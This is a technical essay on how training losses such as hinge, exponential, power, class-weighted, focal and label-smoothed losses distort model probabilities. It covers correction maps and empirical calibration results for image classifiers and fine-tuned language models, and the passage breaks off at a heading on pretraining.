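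For scores F between −1 and 1, hinge loss is also twice the absolute error of q = (1 + F)/2. On a yes, the loss is 1 − F, which equals 2(1 − q).

### Sparse machines hide their probabilities

A support vector machine scores a new input by adding up its weighted similarities to training examples. Many of the weights are zero, and the examples with nonzero weights are called *support vectors*. Having few support vectors makes the machine fast, but Bartlett and Tewari (2007) showed in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities* that this sparseness conflicts with estimating probabilities.

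The familiar example of 100 cases with 80 yeses shows why. At F = 1, each of the 20 noes pulls the score down with a slope of 1. The yeses sit at the corner of their loss curve, where the slope changes from −1 to 0, so each can pull the score up with any strength from 0 to 1. Twenty yeses at full strength balance the noes, and the other sixty can contribute nothing, which leaves 40 support vectors. This matches a limit that Ingo Steinwart proved for hinge loss: the share of support vectors approaches twice the error rate of the best possible classifier. If the number of yeses rises to 90, ten yeses at full strength balance the ten remaining noes, so the score stays at 1 even though η has risen from 0.8 to 0.9.

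Squaring the hinge loss removes the corner and makes the ideal score F = 2η − 1, so (1 + F)/2 recovers η exactly, but every example whose answer is at all uncertain becomes a support vector. Bartlett and Tewari also examined a mixture of one third squared hinge and two thirds plain hinge. Setting the slope of its expected loss to zero gives F = 4η − 2, which rises from −1 at η = 0.25 to 1 at η = 0.75 and stays constant outside that range. At η = 0.8, the score therefore no longer determines η, and 80% of the examples are support vectors, compared with 40% for plain hinge loss.

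Bartlett and Tewari prove that this trade-off holds for a broad class of convex losses. A loss from which η can be recovered at 0.1, for example, needs every example with η between 0.1 and 0.9. Regaining sparseness requires giving up the probabilities near 0 and 1. Bartlett and Tewari suggest that probabilities above 0.95 may not be crucial for prediction, but those probabilities matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to act on a confident answer without checking it.

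### Why Platt scaling works anyway

Engineers routinely get usable probabilities from support vector machines with a method that John Platt published in 1999. *Platt scaling* converts the score to

1/(1 + e^(AF + B)),

where A and B are the two numbers that minimise log loss on labelled data. It works because real machines fall short of the ideal. With finite data and a penalty on complicated functions, the score can't jump from −1 to 1 at the decision boundary. It rises gradually, and inputs far from the boundary usually have both more extreme scores and more certain answers.

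Błasiok and colleagues' single-feature example from the first section, where the true probability jumps at x = −1 and x = 1, shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. If the score must be a straight line through zero with slope a, the expected hinge loss is (1 + a)²/(8a) for any slope of at least 1/3, which is smallest at a = 1, so F = x. The score now varies smoothly, and fitting Platt's formula to it is the same as running logistic regression on x, so it gives the same smooth curve as before and misses both jumps.

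Platt scaling also can't separate inputs that have the same score. Suppose a very flexible model's scores are close to those that minimize expected hinge loss, and half of the inputs it scores near 1 have η = 0.51 while the rest have η = 0.99. Platt scaling gives them all a probability of about 0.75. That is well calibrated, since 75% of the answers are yes, but a user can't tell from it which answers are more likely to be right. More data and a more flexible model usually improve probability estimates, but here they can remove the differences in score that Platt scaling depends on.

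*Coherence Functions with Applications in Large-Margin Classification Methods* (Zhang, Dai and Jordan, 2012) describes an alternative by Wang and colleagues that trains many machines instead of one, each with a different value of π. Each machine multiplies the loss on yeses by 1 − π and the loss on noes by π, which moves its ideal switching point from one half to π. If the true probability of yes is η = 0.83 and π goes up in steps of 0.1, the ideal machines output yes up to π = 0.8 and no from π = 0.9, so the estimate is the midpoint, 0.85.

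Zhang and colleagues' own proposal is to round off the corner. Their loss is ρ ln(1 + e^((1−F)/ρ)) for a yes, with the sign of F reversed for a no, and it approaches hinge loss as ρ shrinks. A correction map exists for every positive ρ, but a small ρ makes it fragile. When η is above one half and ρ is small, the ideal score is approximately

1 + ρ ln((2η − 1)/(1 − η)).

With ρ = 0.1, the probabilities 0.51, 0.8 and 0.99 have ideal scores of 0.68, 1.11 and 1.46. With ρ = 0.01, the scores are 0.97, 1.01 and 1.05, and an error of 0.035 in the score is enough to turn 0.8 into 0.99.

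### Boosting keeps the probability but halves the log-odds

The exponential loss used in boosting has no corner. Its ideal output is half the log-odds, as shown in the first section, and an ordinary sigmoid converts this to 0.667 when η = 0.8. The factor of one half depends only on how F is scaled. Zhang and colleagues put F/2 in the exponent instead of F and get the full log-odds.

Someone who uses the wrong sigmoid will see an S-shaped reliability diagram, because the true odds are the square of the reported odds. Answers reported at 0.6 would be right 69% of the time, and those reported at 0.9 would be right 99% of the time. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found sigmoid-shaped reliability curves for boosted trees in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012, first presented in 2005). The shape alone doesn't confirm this relationship between the odds, since a boosted score also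 depends on how long the training ran and how the analyst rescaled it.

### A family between log loss and the linear loss

Write p for the probability that the model gives to the observed answer. The power losses are

(1 − p^α)/α.

As α approaches 0 this becomes log loss, and at α = 1 it is the linear loss 1 − p. The slope is −p^(α−1). At an interior minimum, as the previous section showed, each true probability is proportional to minus one over the slope at the reported probability. Here that makes η_k proportional to q_k^(1−α), so for α between 0 and 1

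q_k = η_k^(1/(1−α)) / Σ_j η_j^(1/(1−α)).

The table shows the ideal report for a question with two possible answers. With α = 0.5, the ideal report is the true probabilities squared and rescaled to add up to 1, so η = 0.8 gives 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94.

| True η | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.556 | 0.599 | 0.661 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.611 | 0.692 | 0.794 | 0.983 | 1 |
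| 0.8 | 0.824 | 0.941 | 0.990 | 0.999999 | 1 |

Overconfidence can be much worse when there are many possible answers. Suppose one token has a true probability of 0.4 and sixty others have 0.01 each. With α = 0.5, the ideal report for the first token is 0.96, even though that token is wrong 60% of the time.

For α below 1, the correction map raises each reported probability to the power 1 − α and rescales. This is exactly temperature scaling with T = 1/(1 − α) for any number of classes, whereas for focal loss temperature scaling was only an approximation. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) derive the same power relation from a different problem, in which a classifier must do well against the worst distribution compatible with the data. They replace softmax with a conversion tailored to α, and show that their version is a proper loss if the user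 applies the matching correction to the output.

At α = 1 the expected loss is 1 − Σ_k η_k q_k. Moving probability from any other answer to the most likely one always lowers this loss, so the minimiser gives the most likely answer a probability of 1. The expected loss is also the chance that an answer sampled from the model is wrong, so a reward for correct answers alone has the same linear form. Above α = 1 the loss curve is concave, and any spread of probability has a higher expected loss than giving the most likely answer a probability of 1. The correction map then no longer exists.

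When α is negative, the exponent 1/(1 − α) is below 1, so the ideal report is too moderate rather than too extreme. At α = −1 the exponent is 1/2, which gives the same square-root distortion as boosting with the ordinary sigmoid.

### Robustness to wrong labels has the same source

*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) introduced the power losses to deep learning as *generalised cross-entropy*. It built on a proof by Ghosh and colleagues that the linear loss tolerates uniform label noise. If annotators replace some labels at random, with every wrong class equally likely, the true class remains the most common one as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. The linear loss is robust to this noise because its minimiser depends only on which class is most common, and not on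 the class frequencies that a calibrated model's probabilities would match.

The linear loss is also hard to train with. The derivative of the power loss with respect to the logit of the observed class has size p^α(1 − p). At the start of training on 100 classes, p is about 0.01, so log loss has a slope of 0.99, while the linear loss has a slope of 0.0099. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu's network reached at most 38.3% accuracy after 2,000 passes through the data with the linear loss, but reached 39.9% after seven passes with log loss. They recommended an α between 0 and 1 as a compromise, and α = 0.7 is a common choice.

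Bondugula and colleagues measured calibration for log loss and generalised cross-entropy, choosing α separately for each dataset. They used static calibration error, which is similar to ECE but covers the probabilities of all classes. The table shows this error in percent for training on the original labels and on labels with 40% symmetric noise.

| Dataset | Log loss, original | Power loss, original | Log loss, noisy | Power loss, noisy |
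|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 5.3 | 5.5 | 33.5 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 25.3 | 13.0 |
| SVHN | 4.2 | 2.6 | 32.6 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.2 | 22.9 | 6.1 | 37.2 |

Models trained with the two losses are about equally well calibrated on the original labels. This is consistent with the power map, because most of these images have an obvious class, and the map hardly changes probabilities already near 1.

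With noisy labels, the power loss did much better on three of the four datasets, probably because its exaggeration roughly cancels the noise. With ten classes and 40% noise, the correct class of an unambiguous image has a probability of 0.6 among the training labels. Log loss leads the model toward that value, which is far too low on clean test images, while the power loss with α = 0.7 leads it toward 0.998. But α doesn't depend on how much noise there is, and the same exaggeration would be an error if the labels varied because the images were ambiguous. On CIFAR-100, the power loss was much worse calibrated, though more accurate (51% compared with 42%).

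### Fine-tuning language models on −p

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce example answers token by token, normally with log loss. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Log Likelihood* that log loss can be the wrong choice for a model that already knows a subject. Worked solutions run to thousands of tokens, some of them noisy, and forcing the model to match every token may do harm. They compared log loss with other objectives across 8 models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. Their main alternative was −p, which differs from the linear loss only by a constant, and they also tested other powers of p, up to −p^10.

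Which objective won depended on how well the model knew the material beforehand. These are some of their scores, in percent.

| Task and model | Log loss | −p |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Low-resource languages, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| Figfont puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

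Before fine-tuning, the models gave the training tokens an average probability of about 0.8 for mathematics, between 0.5 and 0.6 for medicine, and at most 0.07 for the puzzles, which contain words drawn with keyboard characters. The −p loss failed on the puzzles because its slope, given by p^α(1 − p), is close to zero for a token whose probability starts near zero. In a test of general instruction-following, the −p model won 41% of comparisons with the log-loss model at 3 billion parameters and 57.5% at 14 billion.

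Label noise also affected which loss scored higher. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 95.0 with log loss and 93.4 with −p. After Li and colleagues added a little noise to the training labels, the score with log loss fell to 27.0, while the score with −p fell only to 91.6.

On mathematics, accuracy rose with α up to about 1 and then stayed stable up to 10. On the puzzles, α = 0.1 was best. The stability at high α hides a complication for anyone interpreting the model's confidence. Above α = 1, certainty in a less likely answer is also a local minimum, and training can get stuck there. For a question with two answers, gradient descent raises q only if

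q/(1 − q) > ((1 − η)/η)^(1/(α−1)).

With α = 10 and η = 0.99, the threshold is q = 0.375. A model that starts below it, at q = 0.3, would move toward certainty in the wrong answer, even though 99% of the training examples contradict that answer. Near-certainty after such training may reflect the model's starting probability more than the data.

Li and colleagues reported accuracy, similarity to the correct text, win rates and the average probability of the training tokens, but did not measure calibration. On mathematics, the average probability was higher after training with −p than with log loss, but −p maximises this average, so the increase does not show whether the probabilities are accurate. They suggest choosing an objective by checking how much probability the base model assigns to the training data. This check is sensible before fine-tuning but would be much harder to interpret after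 training with −p.

Part of the gain on mathematics may also come from sampling the answers at temperature 1, where a model with sharper probabilities picks unlikely tokens less often. Lowering the log-loss model's temperature has a similar effect without retraining. The medical and puzzle tests used temperature 0, where sharpness alone makes no difference. Comparing the models on mathematics, each at its best temperature, would show how much of the 14-point gain is due to better answers.

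They also tried log loss that leaves out tokens with a probability below 0.2, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 38.2% on mathematics, slightly above −p. If the cut-off follows the model's current probabilities, this objective distorts confidence less than −p does. For true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, a model that starts there drops the last two tokens and settles at 0.625 and 0.375, whereas −p puts all the probability on the first token. Much of the benefit may therefore be available without pushing the model to put all its probability on one token.

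Language models have also been trained with the linear objective under the name *Dynamic Fine-Tuning*, which *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced. This method multiplies the log loss on each token by the model's probability for that token, and treats the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient of −ln p is −1/p times the gradient of p, so multiplying by p leaves exactly the gradient of −p. The multiplier must be treated as a constant because differentiating −p ln p in full would make training lower the probability of any observed token that started below 0.37.

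*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that Dynamic Fine-Tuning eventually puts all probability on the most likely token, provided no other token ties with it, as the α = 1 calculation predicts. *PriFT* (2026) tracked the tokens of one training example through successive checkpoints of Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Many tokens that started with a high probability quickly moved close to 1, while many unlikely ones stayed near 0. Ordinary fine-tuning showed a weaker version of this split. The tokens that stayed near 0 were part of the example answer, so the model was becoming more certain without learning them.

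*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) describes two later methods that also reduce the influence of some tokens. ProFit masks low-probability tokens, and EAFT weakens the training signal where the model confidently predicts something other than the example. For any method that multiplies log loss by a frozen weight W(p), the updates balance when each q_k is proportional to η_k W(q_k). If the weight increases with p, likely tokens end up with more than their share of probability. The selective method in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* also sharpens the distribution compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but leaves the alternatives with noticeable probability.

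## Do trained networks bend the way the theory predicts?

The distortion maps assume that a network reaches the ideal minimum, but real networks usually don't. Class weighting gives the cleanest test of whether the maps still hold, because an engineer can train the same network on the same data with several different weights, and the theory predicts the effect of each weight exactly.

### Class weighting shifts the log-odds

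Engineers often give one class a larger weight in the loss, either because the class is rare or because missing it does serious harm. The weight is b on a yes and 1 − b on a no. Suppose a network gives the same output for 10,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia. With b = 0.99, each X-ray with pneumonia counts 99 times as much as one without it. The 100 X-rays with pneumonia then count as much as the other 9,900 together, so the weighted loss is lowest when the network reports a 50% probability of pneumonia, although the true probability is 1%.

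In general, the expected weighted log loss is

−bη ln q − (1 − b)(1 − η) ln(1 − q),

and setting its slope to zero gives

q = bη/(bη + (1 − b)(1 − η)).

The reported odds are the true odds multiplied by b/(1 − b), so the log-odds shift by the same amount at every input. The shift is zero for b = 0.5 and ln 99, or about 4.6, for b = 0.99. Any strictly proper loss gives the same map when weighted this way, because its weight function w multiplies the whole slope, so it doesn't change where the slope is zero.

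| True η | Report, b = 0.5 | Report, b = 0.9 | Report, b = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.917 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The correction map is η = (1 − b)q/(b + (1 − 2b)q). It also works if the engineer copies each pneumonia case 99 times instead of changing the loss, since both methods have the same expected loss.

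Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested the map on 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained a 121-layer image network to detect pneumonia with b set to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. For each weight, they sorted the X-rays into ten groups by score and compared each group's average score with its rate of pneumonia. With b = 0.5, the scores matched the rates. With b = 0.9 and 0.99, the scores were far too high, and the measured curves were close to the predicted ones. Applying the correction map made these scores agree with the rates.

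The setup made this agreement easier to achieve. Caplin and colleagues ended each training run when the loss on separate validation images stopped improving, and they averaged the scores of 80 networks for each X-ray. They say the averaging probably explains why the corrected scores were so well calibrated, since single deep networks are often overconfident. The experiment therefore supports the map for a system with most of its overfitting removed. The researchers also judged the fit from plots and studied only one disease.

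Caplin and colleagues call the reports they observed *loss-calibrated*, meaning that replacing every instance of one report with another could never lower the training loss. Suppose that 1% of the X-rays scored 0.5 show pneumonia. With b = 0.99, these scores are badly calibrated but loss-calibrated, because 0.5 is the best single score for that group. If 3% of them showed pneumonia, a score of 0.75 would have a lower weighted loss, so the original scores would not be loss-calibrated either. For a strictly proper loss, calibration and loss calibration are the same. For any loss with a correction map, reports are loss-calibrated exactly when the corrected reports are calibrated.

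Like ordinary calibration, loss-calibration doesn't require the network to have learned much. The correction map recovers the probability that fits what the network has learned, and that probability may be far from the true η for a particular patient.

### Weighting also changes what the network learns

If a class weight only shifted the log-odds, applying it before or after training would give the same result. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two options in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained some networks with one class weighted 99 to 1 against every other class. They trained others without weights, then multiplied the reported probability of the chosen class by 99 and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. The table shows the average weighted loss on test data over five runs, where lower is better. Only the weighted networks were trained on this loss. The last two rows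 are for the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Class with the extra weight | Weighted training | Weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss in every row. For pneumonia, even the worst of those five runs had a lower loss (0.755) than the best run trained with the weights (0.796). The networks' choices of class improved less. When Autor and colleagues scored these choices, counting the emphasised class 99 times as heavily, the score rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but stayed the same for enlarged heart and infiltration.

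In their explanation, a training loss determines both which probability the network should report, given what it has learned so far, and how much further learning reduces the loss. A 99-to-1 weight sets the report correctly but can make the reduction from further learning very small. Suppose a network reports the same probability for two equally common kinds of X-ray, with true pneumonia rates of 0.3 and 0.7. If it learns to tell them apart, its average log loss falls by 0.082. Under a 99-to-1 weight, scaled so that the two weights average 1, the loss falls by only 0.003, because the network was already reporting 0.99 for both kinds, close to the values that minimize the weighted loss, 0.977 and 0.996. Scaling up both weights doesn't help, because engineers would normally have to use smaller training steps to compensate.

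The weight function shows where this effect is strongest. For weighted log loss, written in terms of the corrected probability and with the same scaling, it equals the weight function of ordinary log loss multiplied by

2b(1 − b)/(bη + (1 − b)(1 − η)).

With b = 0.99, this factor is about 1/25 at η = 0.5, exactly 1 at η = 0.01, and 1.8 at η = 0.001. Weighted training therefore penalises errors on very unlikely cases at least as heavily as ordinary training does. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting could help learning at such extremes.

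This makes their explanation less convincing for pneumonia, which appeared in only 0.3% of their training images, so most true probabilities were probably low. The explanation fits the CIFAR-10 result better. Cats had a weight of 9.2 there and each of the other nine classes had a weight of 0.09, so learning to tell a dog from a truck would have reduced the loss very little.

Statistical noise could also explain the pneumonia result. With a 99-to-1 weight, 0.3% of the images carry nearly a quarter of the total weight, so the network's estimates depend heavily on a few cases. Autor and colleagues reject a similar explanation because unweighted networks did worse than weighted ones when their reports were left unadjusted. But an unweighted network's unadjusted reports estimate η instead of the weighted target, so they would do badly on the weighted loss however well the network had learned.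 Whether or not noise explains the result, the correction map can undo the shift in a weighted network's reports but can't restore information that the network failed to learn.

### Why proper training made networks overconfident

Log loss is strictly proper, yet Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that image networks trained with it were often badly overconfident. During training, the log loss on new images fell and then rose. Dividing the logits by a fitted temperature lowered that loss and made the probabilities less extreme. The overconfidence is caused by a *generalisation gap*, a difference between performance on the training data and on new data.

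Suppose a two-class network classifies every training image correctly with a confidence of 0.95, and classifies 95% of new images correctly with the same confidence, so it is well calibrated on new images. If training then doubles all the logits, the confidence rises to 0.997 and the network's answers stay the same. The training loss falls from 0.051 to 0.003, but the loss on new images rises from 0.199 to 0.297 because the loss on each wrong answer nearly doubles. Training still keeps increasing the logits, since the network makes no errors on the training images that would raise the training loss. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 would restore the original confidence.

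*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia et al., 2020) reports this process in a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 passes through the data. After pass 150, the average log loss on test images rose sharply. The whole rise came from misclassified images, since the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The probabilities became more extreme for both groups. The weights in the last layer also grew, as larger logits would require.

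Focal loss slows this growth. Its gradient for the last layer equals the log-loss gradient multiplied by φ(p), the function from the focal correction formula, where p is the probability of the correct class. With γ = 3, φ is above 1 when p is below about 0.25, so confidence initially grows faster than under log loss. At p = 0.9, φ is only 0.004, so the image has almost no further effect on training. If every training image has one fixed label and the network can fit them all, focal loss is still lowest at complete certainty, but the network approaches it much more slowly.

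Mukhoti and colleagues then compared several losses. The table gives the ECE on test data in percent, with the best-fitting temperature in brackets. A temperature above 1 means the network was overconfident overall, and one below 1 means it was underconfident. The first three rows are for 50-layer image networks and the last two for text classifiers.

| Dataset (classes) | Log loss | Squared error | Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
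|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 4.4 (2.5) | 1.8 (1.1) | 3.0 (0.9) | 1.5 (1.1) |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 17.5 (2.1) | 6.5 (1.1) | 7.8 (1.1) | 5.1 (1.1) |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200) | 15.3 (1.4) | 4.4 (0.9) | 15.2 (0.7) | 1.9 (1.0) |
| 20 Newsgroups (20) | 17.9 (3.4) | 13.6 (2.3) | 4.8 (1.1) | 8.7 (1.5) |
| SST film reviews (2) | 7.4 (1.8) | 9.0 (2.5) | 4.8 (1.2) | 16.1 (0.5) |

Properness alone doesn't predict these results. Log loss and squared error are both strictly proper, but their calibration errors on CIFAR-100 differ by 11 percentage points. Focal loss, which is not proper, did best on the three image datasets and worst on the film reviews, where its fitted temperature of 0.5 indicates strong underconfidence.

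The temperatures nevertheless show the predicted distortion. Komisarenko and Kull's fitted approximation implies that, for two classes and γ = 3, focal loss makes logits about 3.7 times too small. On the film reviews, the log-loss network's logits were 1.8 times too large. If the focal network overfitted to the same degree, its fitted temperature should be 1.8/3.7, or 0.49, which is close to the measured value of 0.5.

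The rule also predicts a weaker shift with more classes, 2.8 for three classes and 2.3 for four. The log-loss temperature divided by the focal temperature is 3.6 for the two-class reviews, 2.3 for both CIFAR-10 and 20 Newsgroups, 1.9 for CIFAR-100 and 1.4 for Tiny-ImageNet. This is only a rough check, because the datasets differ in more than the number of classes and the temperatures are rounded to one decimal place. But it suggests that focal loss produced the predicted underconfidence in all five datasets, and that overfitting hid it in most of them.

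### Correcting an overfitted network can make it worse

The focal correction can worsen the calibration of an overfitted network. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that, with a 110-layer network, the correction worsened calibration on CIFAR-10 but greatly improved it on SVHN, a larger set of photographed house numbers. The correction became less useful as they reduced the training data or enlarged the network.

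The value of γ that gave the best calibration without correction changed in the same way. On CIFAR-10, it was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer network and 2 for a 110-layer network. When the 110-layer network had only a tenth of the training images, the best γ rose to 3. An engineer who picks γ by its calibration error is therefore matching one error to another, and the best setting may change with the data or the network. In further tests on 30 datasets, focal loss usually gave worse calibration than log loss, and the correction made the two similar.

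Other remedies for overfitting also made the correction useful again. Charoenphakdee and colleagues combined focal loss with label smoothing, or fitted a temperature that minimised focal loss on validation data. In both cases, a larger γ always made the uncorrected probabilities worse, and the correction helped on every dataset they tried, as the theory predicts for a network close to the ideal minimiser.

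### When a proper loss does guarantee calibration

Błasiok and colleagues proved that a model trained with a proper loss is close to calibrated if no smooth adjustment of its reports would lower its loss on new data by much (see the first section). Temperature scaling is a smooth adjustment, so if a temperature of 2.1 greatly lowers the log loss on new images, the network fails this condition.

Błasiok and colleagues also show how a training procedure can meet the condition without a separate calibration step. Suppose it minimizes the sum of a proper loss and a complexity penalty within some family of models. The result is provably close to calibrated if smoothly adjusting any model's reports gives another model in the family and adds little to the penalty. Logistic regression fails the first requirement because it can usually only make its S-curve sharper or flatter. A deep network can represent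 many more adjustments with a few extra layers.

The proof by Błasiok and colleagues assumes unlimited data and doesn't show that ordinary training finds the required minimum. They think it plausible that it does, because training would probably have already found any such easy improvement. Newer networks give this guess some support. Caplin and colleagues cite a comparison of 180 image classifiers by Minderer and colleagues (2021), in which the most accurate recent models were also well calibrated.

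For a non-proper loss with a correction map, the matching condition is that the reports are loss-calibrated on new data. The X-ray networks came close to meeting this condition, but the large CIFAR-10 networks did not.

### Label smoothing does more than its formula predicts

In the table from Mukhoti and colleagues, label smoothing with ε = 0.05 made the Tiny-ImageNet network underconfident, with an ECE of 15%. The theory predicts underconfidence, but an ideal model's confidence would shift by at most 5 percentage points at any input. Most of the error must therefore have come from how smoothing changes training on a finite dataset.

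Early results with label smoothing were more favourable. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that it reduced the ECE from 15.0% to 2.4% on CIFAR-100, from 7.1% to 3.5% on the image collection ImageNet, and from 5.6% to 1.9% for next-word predictions in English–German translation. Temperature scaling did slightly better, with 2.1%, 2.2% and 1.8% respectively. Smoothing also improved the translations but worsened the log loss on new text. Choosing a better temperature for the ordinary model did not make its translations as good.

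Müller and colleagues also found that smoothing removed information from the networks. Every wrong class has the same target, ε/K, so training pushes the network to treat each image as equally unlike all the wrong classes. In an ordinary network, some poodles looked more like a tench (a kind of fish) than others, but smoothing almost erased these differences. In another experiment, they trained small "student" networks to copy the probabilities of a larger "teacher" that recognised handwritten digits. An ordinary teacher had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

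The ideal map predicts no such loss, because it is a straight line and can be inverted. But it assumes that each input appears many times with its true mix of labels. When each image appears with a single label, the smoothed targets contain no information about which wrong answers were plausible.

### Smoothing in language-model fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on example instructions and replies often makes it overconfident. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three open models on three instruction datasets, with ε = 0 and ε = 0.1, and measured calibration on multiple-choice questions. These are the ECEs, in percent, on the exam benchmark MMLU.

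| Model | Dataset | No smoothing | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 13.4 | 9.4 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Alpaca | 11.3 | 7.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B | OpenHermes | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | Alpaca | 34.3 | 12.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | OpenHermes | 35.3 | 1.6 |

Smoothing reduced the calibration error in every combination of model, dataset and benchmark, and accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most.

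*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to two benchmarks of exam questions, one in 29 languages and the other in 42. In Yoruba, which does not appear in the fine-tuning data, ordinary fine-tuning raised confidence without raising accuracy, and smoothing reduced the excess. Averaged over the 42 languages, fine-tuning Gemma2-2B on OpenHermes raised its accuracy from 33% to 37% and its ECE from 5% to 32%. With smoothing, accuracy was again 37% and the ECE was 4%. Smoothing helped much less for Llama-3.1-8B on the harder 29-language benchmark, where it lowered the ECE only from 15.9% to 15.3%.

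The distortion map can't explain the large improvements. Smoothing multiplies every original probability by 0.9 and spreads ε over the whole vocabulary, which may contain 256,000 tokens, so each token gains less than one millionth. Huang and colleagues rescale the scores of the listed answers to add up to 1, which cancels the factor of 0.9. An ideal smoothed model would therefore report nearly the same confidence in its chosen answer as an ideal ordinary one. Smoothing probably helps by stopping the logits from growing too large during fine-tuning.

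The benefit of smoothing nearly disappeared in some small models. In 2025 experiments by Huang and colleagues, smoothing clearly improved an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model, but helped the 3-billion-parameter version less and the 1-billion-parameter version least. They attribute this to a limit on how confident a small model can be. A language model computes its logits from D numbers, where D is its hidden size. If those numbers and the final layer's weights are bounded, the largest possible gap between one logit and the rest grows only with √D. A model with a larger vocabulary needs a larger gap to reach the same confidence. For one token to have a probability of 0.9 while the others share the rest equally, its logit must exceed theirs by 12.6 with 32,000 tokens and by 14.7 with 256,000. A model that can't produce such gaps has little overconfidence for smoothing to remove, and smoothing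 can't correct underconfidence.

The Gemma2-2B results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. The model has a hidden size of only 2,304 and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table and benefited most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma2's cap on its logits, which they say lets small models become overconfident. But a cap makes large logits smaller, which should limit confidence further according to their theorem. The pattern across the LLaMA3 models may be real, but vocabulary and hidden size don't yet predict which models smoothing will help.

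### Better calibration with a worse ranking

Many systems use confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a person. This requires right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* reports that label smoothing damages this ranking in both image classification and street-scene labelling, more so when the smoothing is stronger. When at most 1% of the accepted answers on ImageNet could be wrong, almost none of the smoothed networks' answers could be accepted.

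In one test, the researchers mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same kinds of object, which the networks had not trained on. They accepted only the 10% of answers with the highest confidence.

| Training | Error rate on accepted photographs | Error rate on accepted sketches | Total errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.2% | 6.4% | 168 |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 470 |
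| Smoothing, ε = 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 905 |

The smoothed networks made fewer errors over all the images, but more of their errors were among their most confident answers.

The paper explains this through the gradient. Compared with log loss, smoothing adds a gradient term of size ε(η − 1/K) that pushes down the logit of the chosen class, where η is the true probability that the choice is right and K is the number of classes. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes reports 0.9 for two images, but its answer has a 95% chance of being right on one and a 60% chance on the other. With ε = 0.1, the extra term is 0.095 for the better answer and 0.060 for the worse one, so the better answer loses more confidence. An ideal model would report different confidences for the two images, which is why the ideal map preserves the ranking. The damage to the ranking depends on the network fitting some inputs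 better than others, and the sketches made the fit more uneven.

The logits still contain part of the information needed to repair the ranking. In smoothed networks, wrong answers tend to have a higher top logit than right answers with the same reported probability. Softmax hides this difference because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The paper's recommended repair subtracts the average logit, divides the logits by a measure of their overall size, and ranks the answers by the largest result. It recovered most of the lost performance in smoothed networks and made little difference to networks trained with log loss. The correction map for label smoothing can't repair the ranking, because it raises or lowers the reported probabilities without changing their order.

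## What do the stages of language-model training do to answer probabilities?

Pretraining a language model minimises log loss on a huge body of text, and supervised fine-tuning minimises it on example answers. The last training stage usually rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, and its objective is generally not proper when someone reads the model's output as confidence.

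We can compare the stages using one exam question with four options, where the model can rule out C and D. Among the questions that the model can't tell apart from this one, A is right 80% of the time and B 20%. The true probability of A is therefore η = 0.8, and q is the probability the model assigns to A.

### Pretraining

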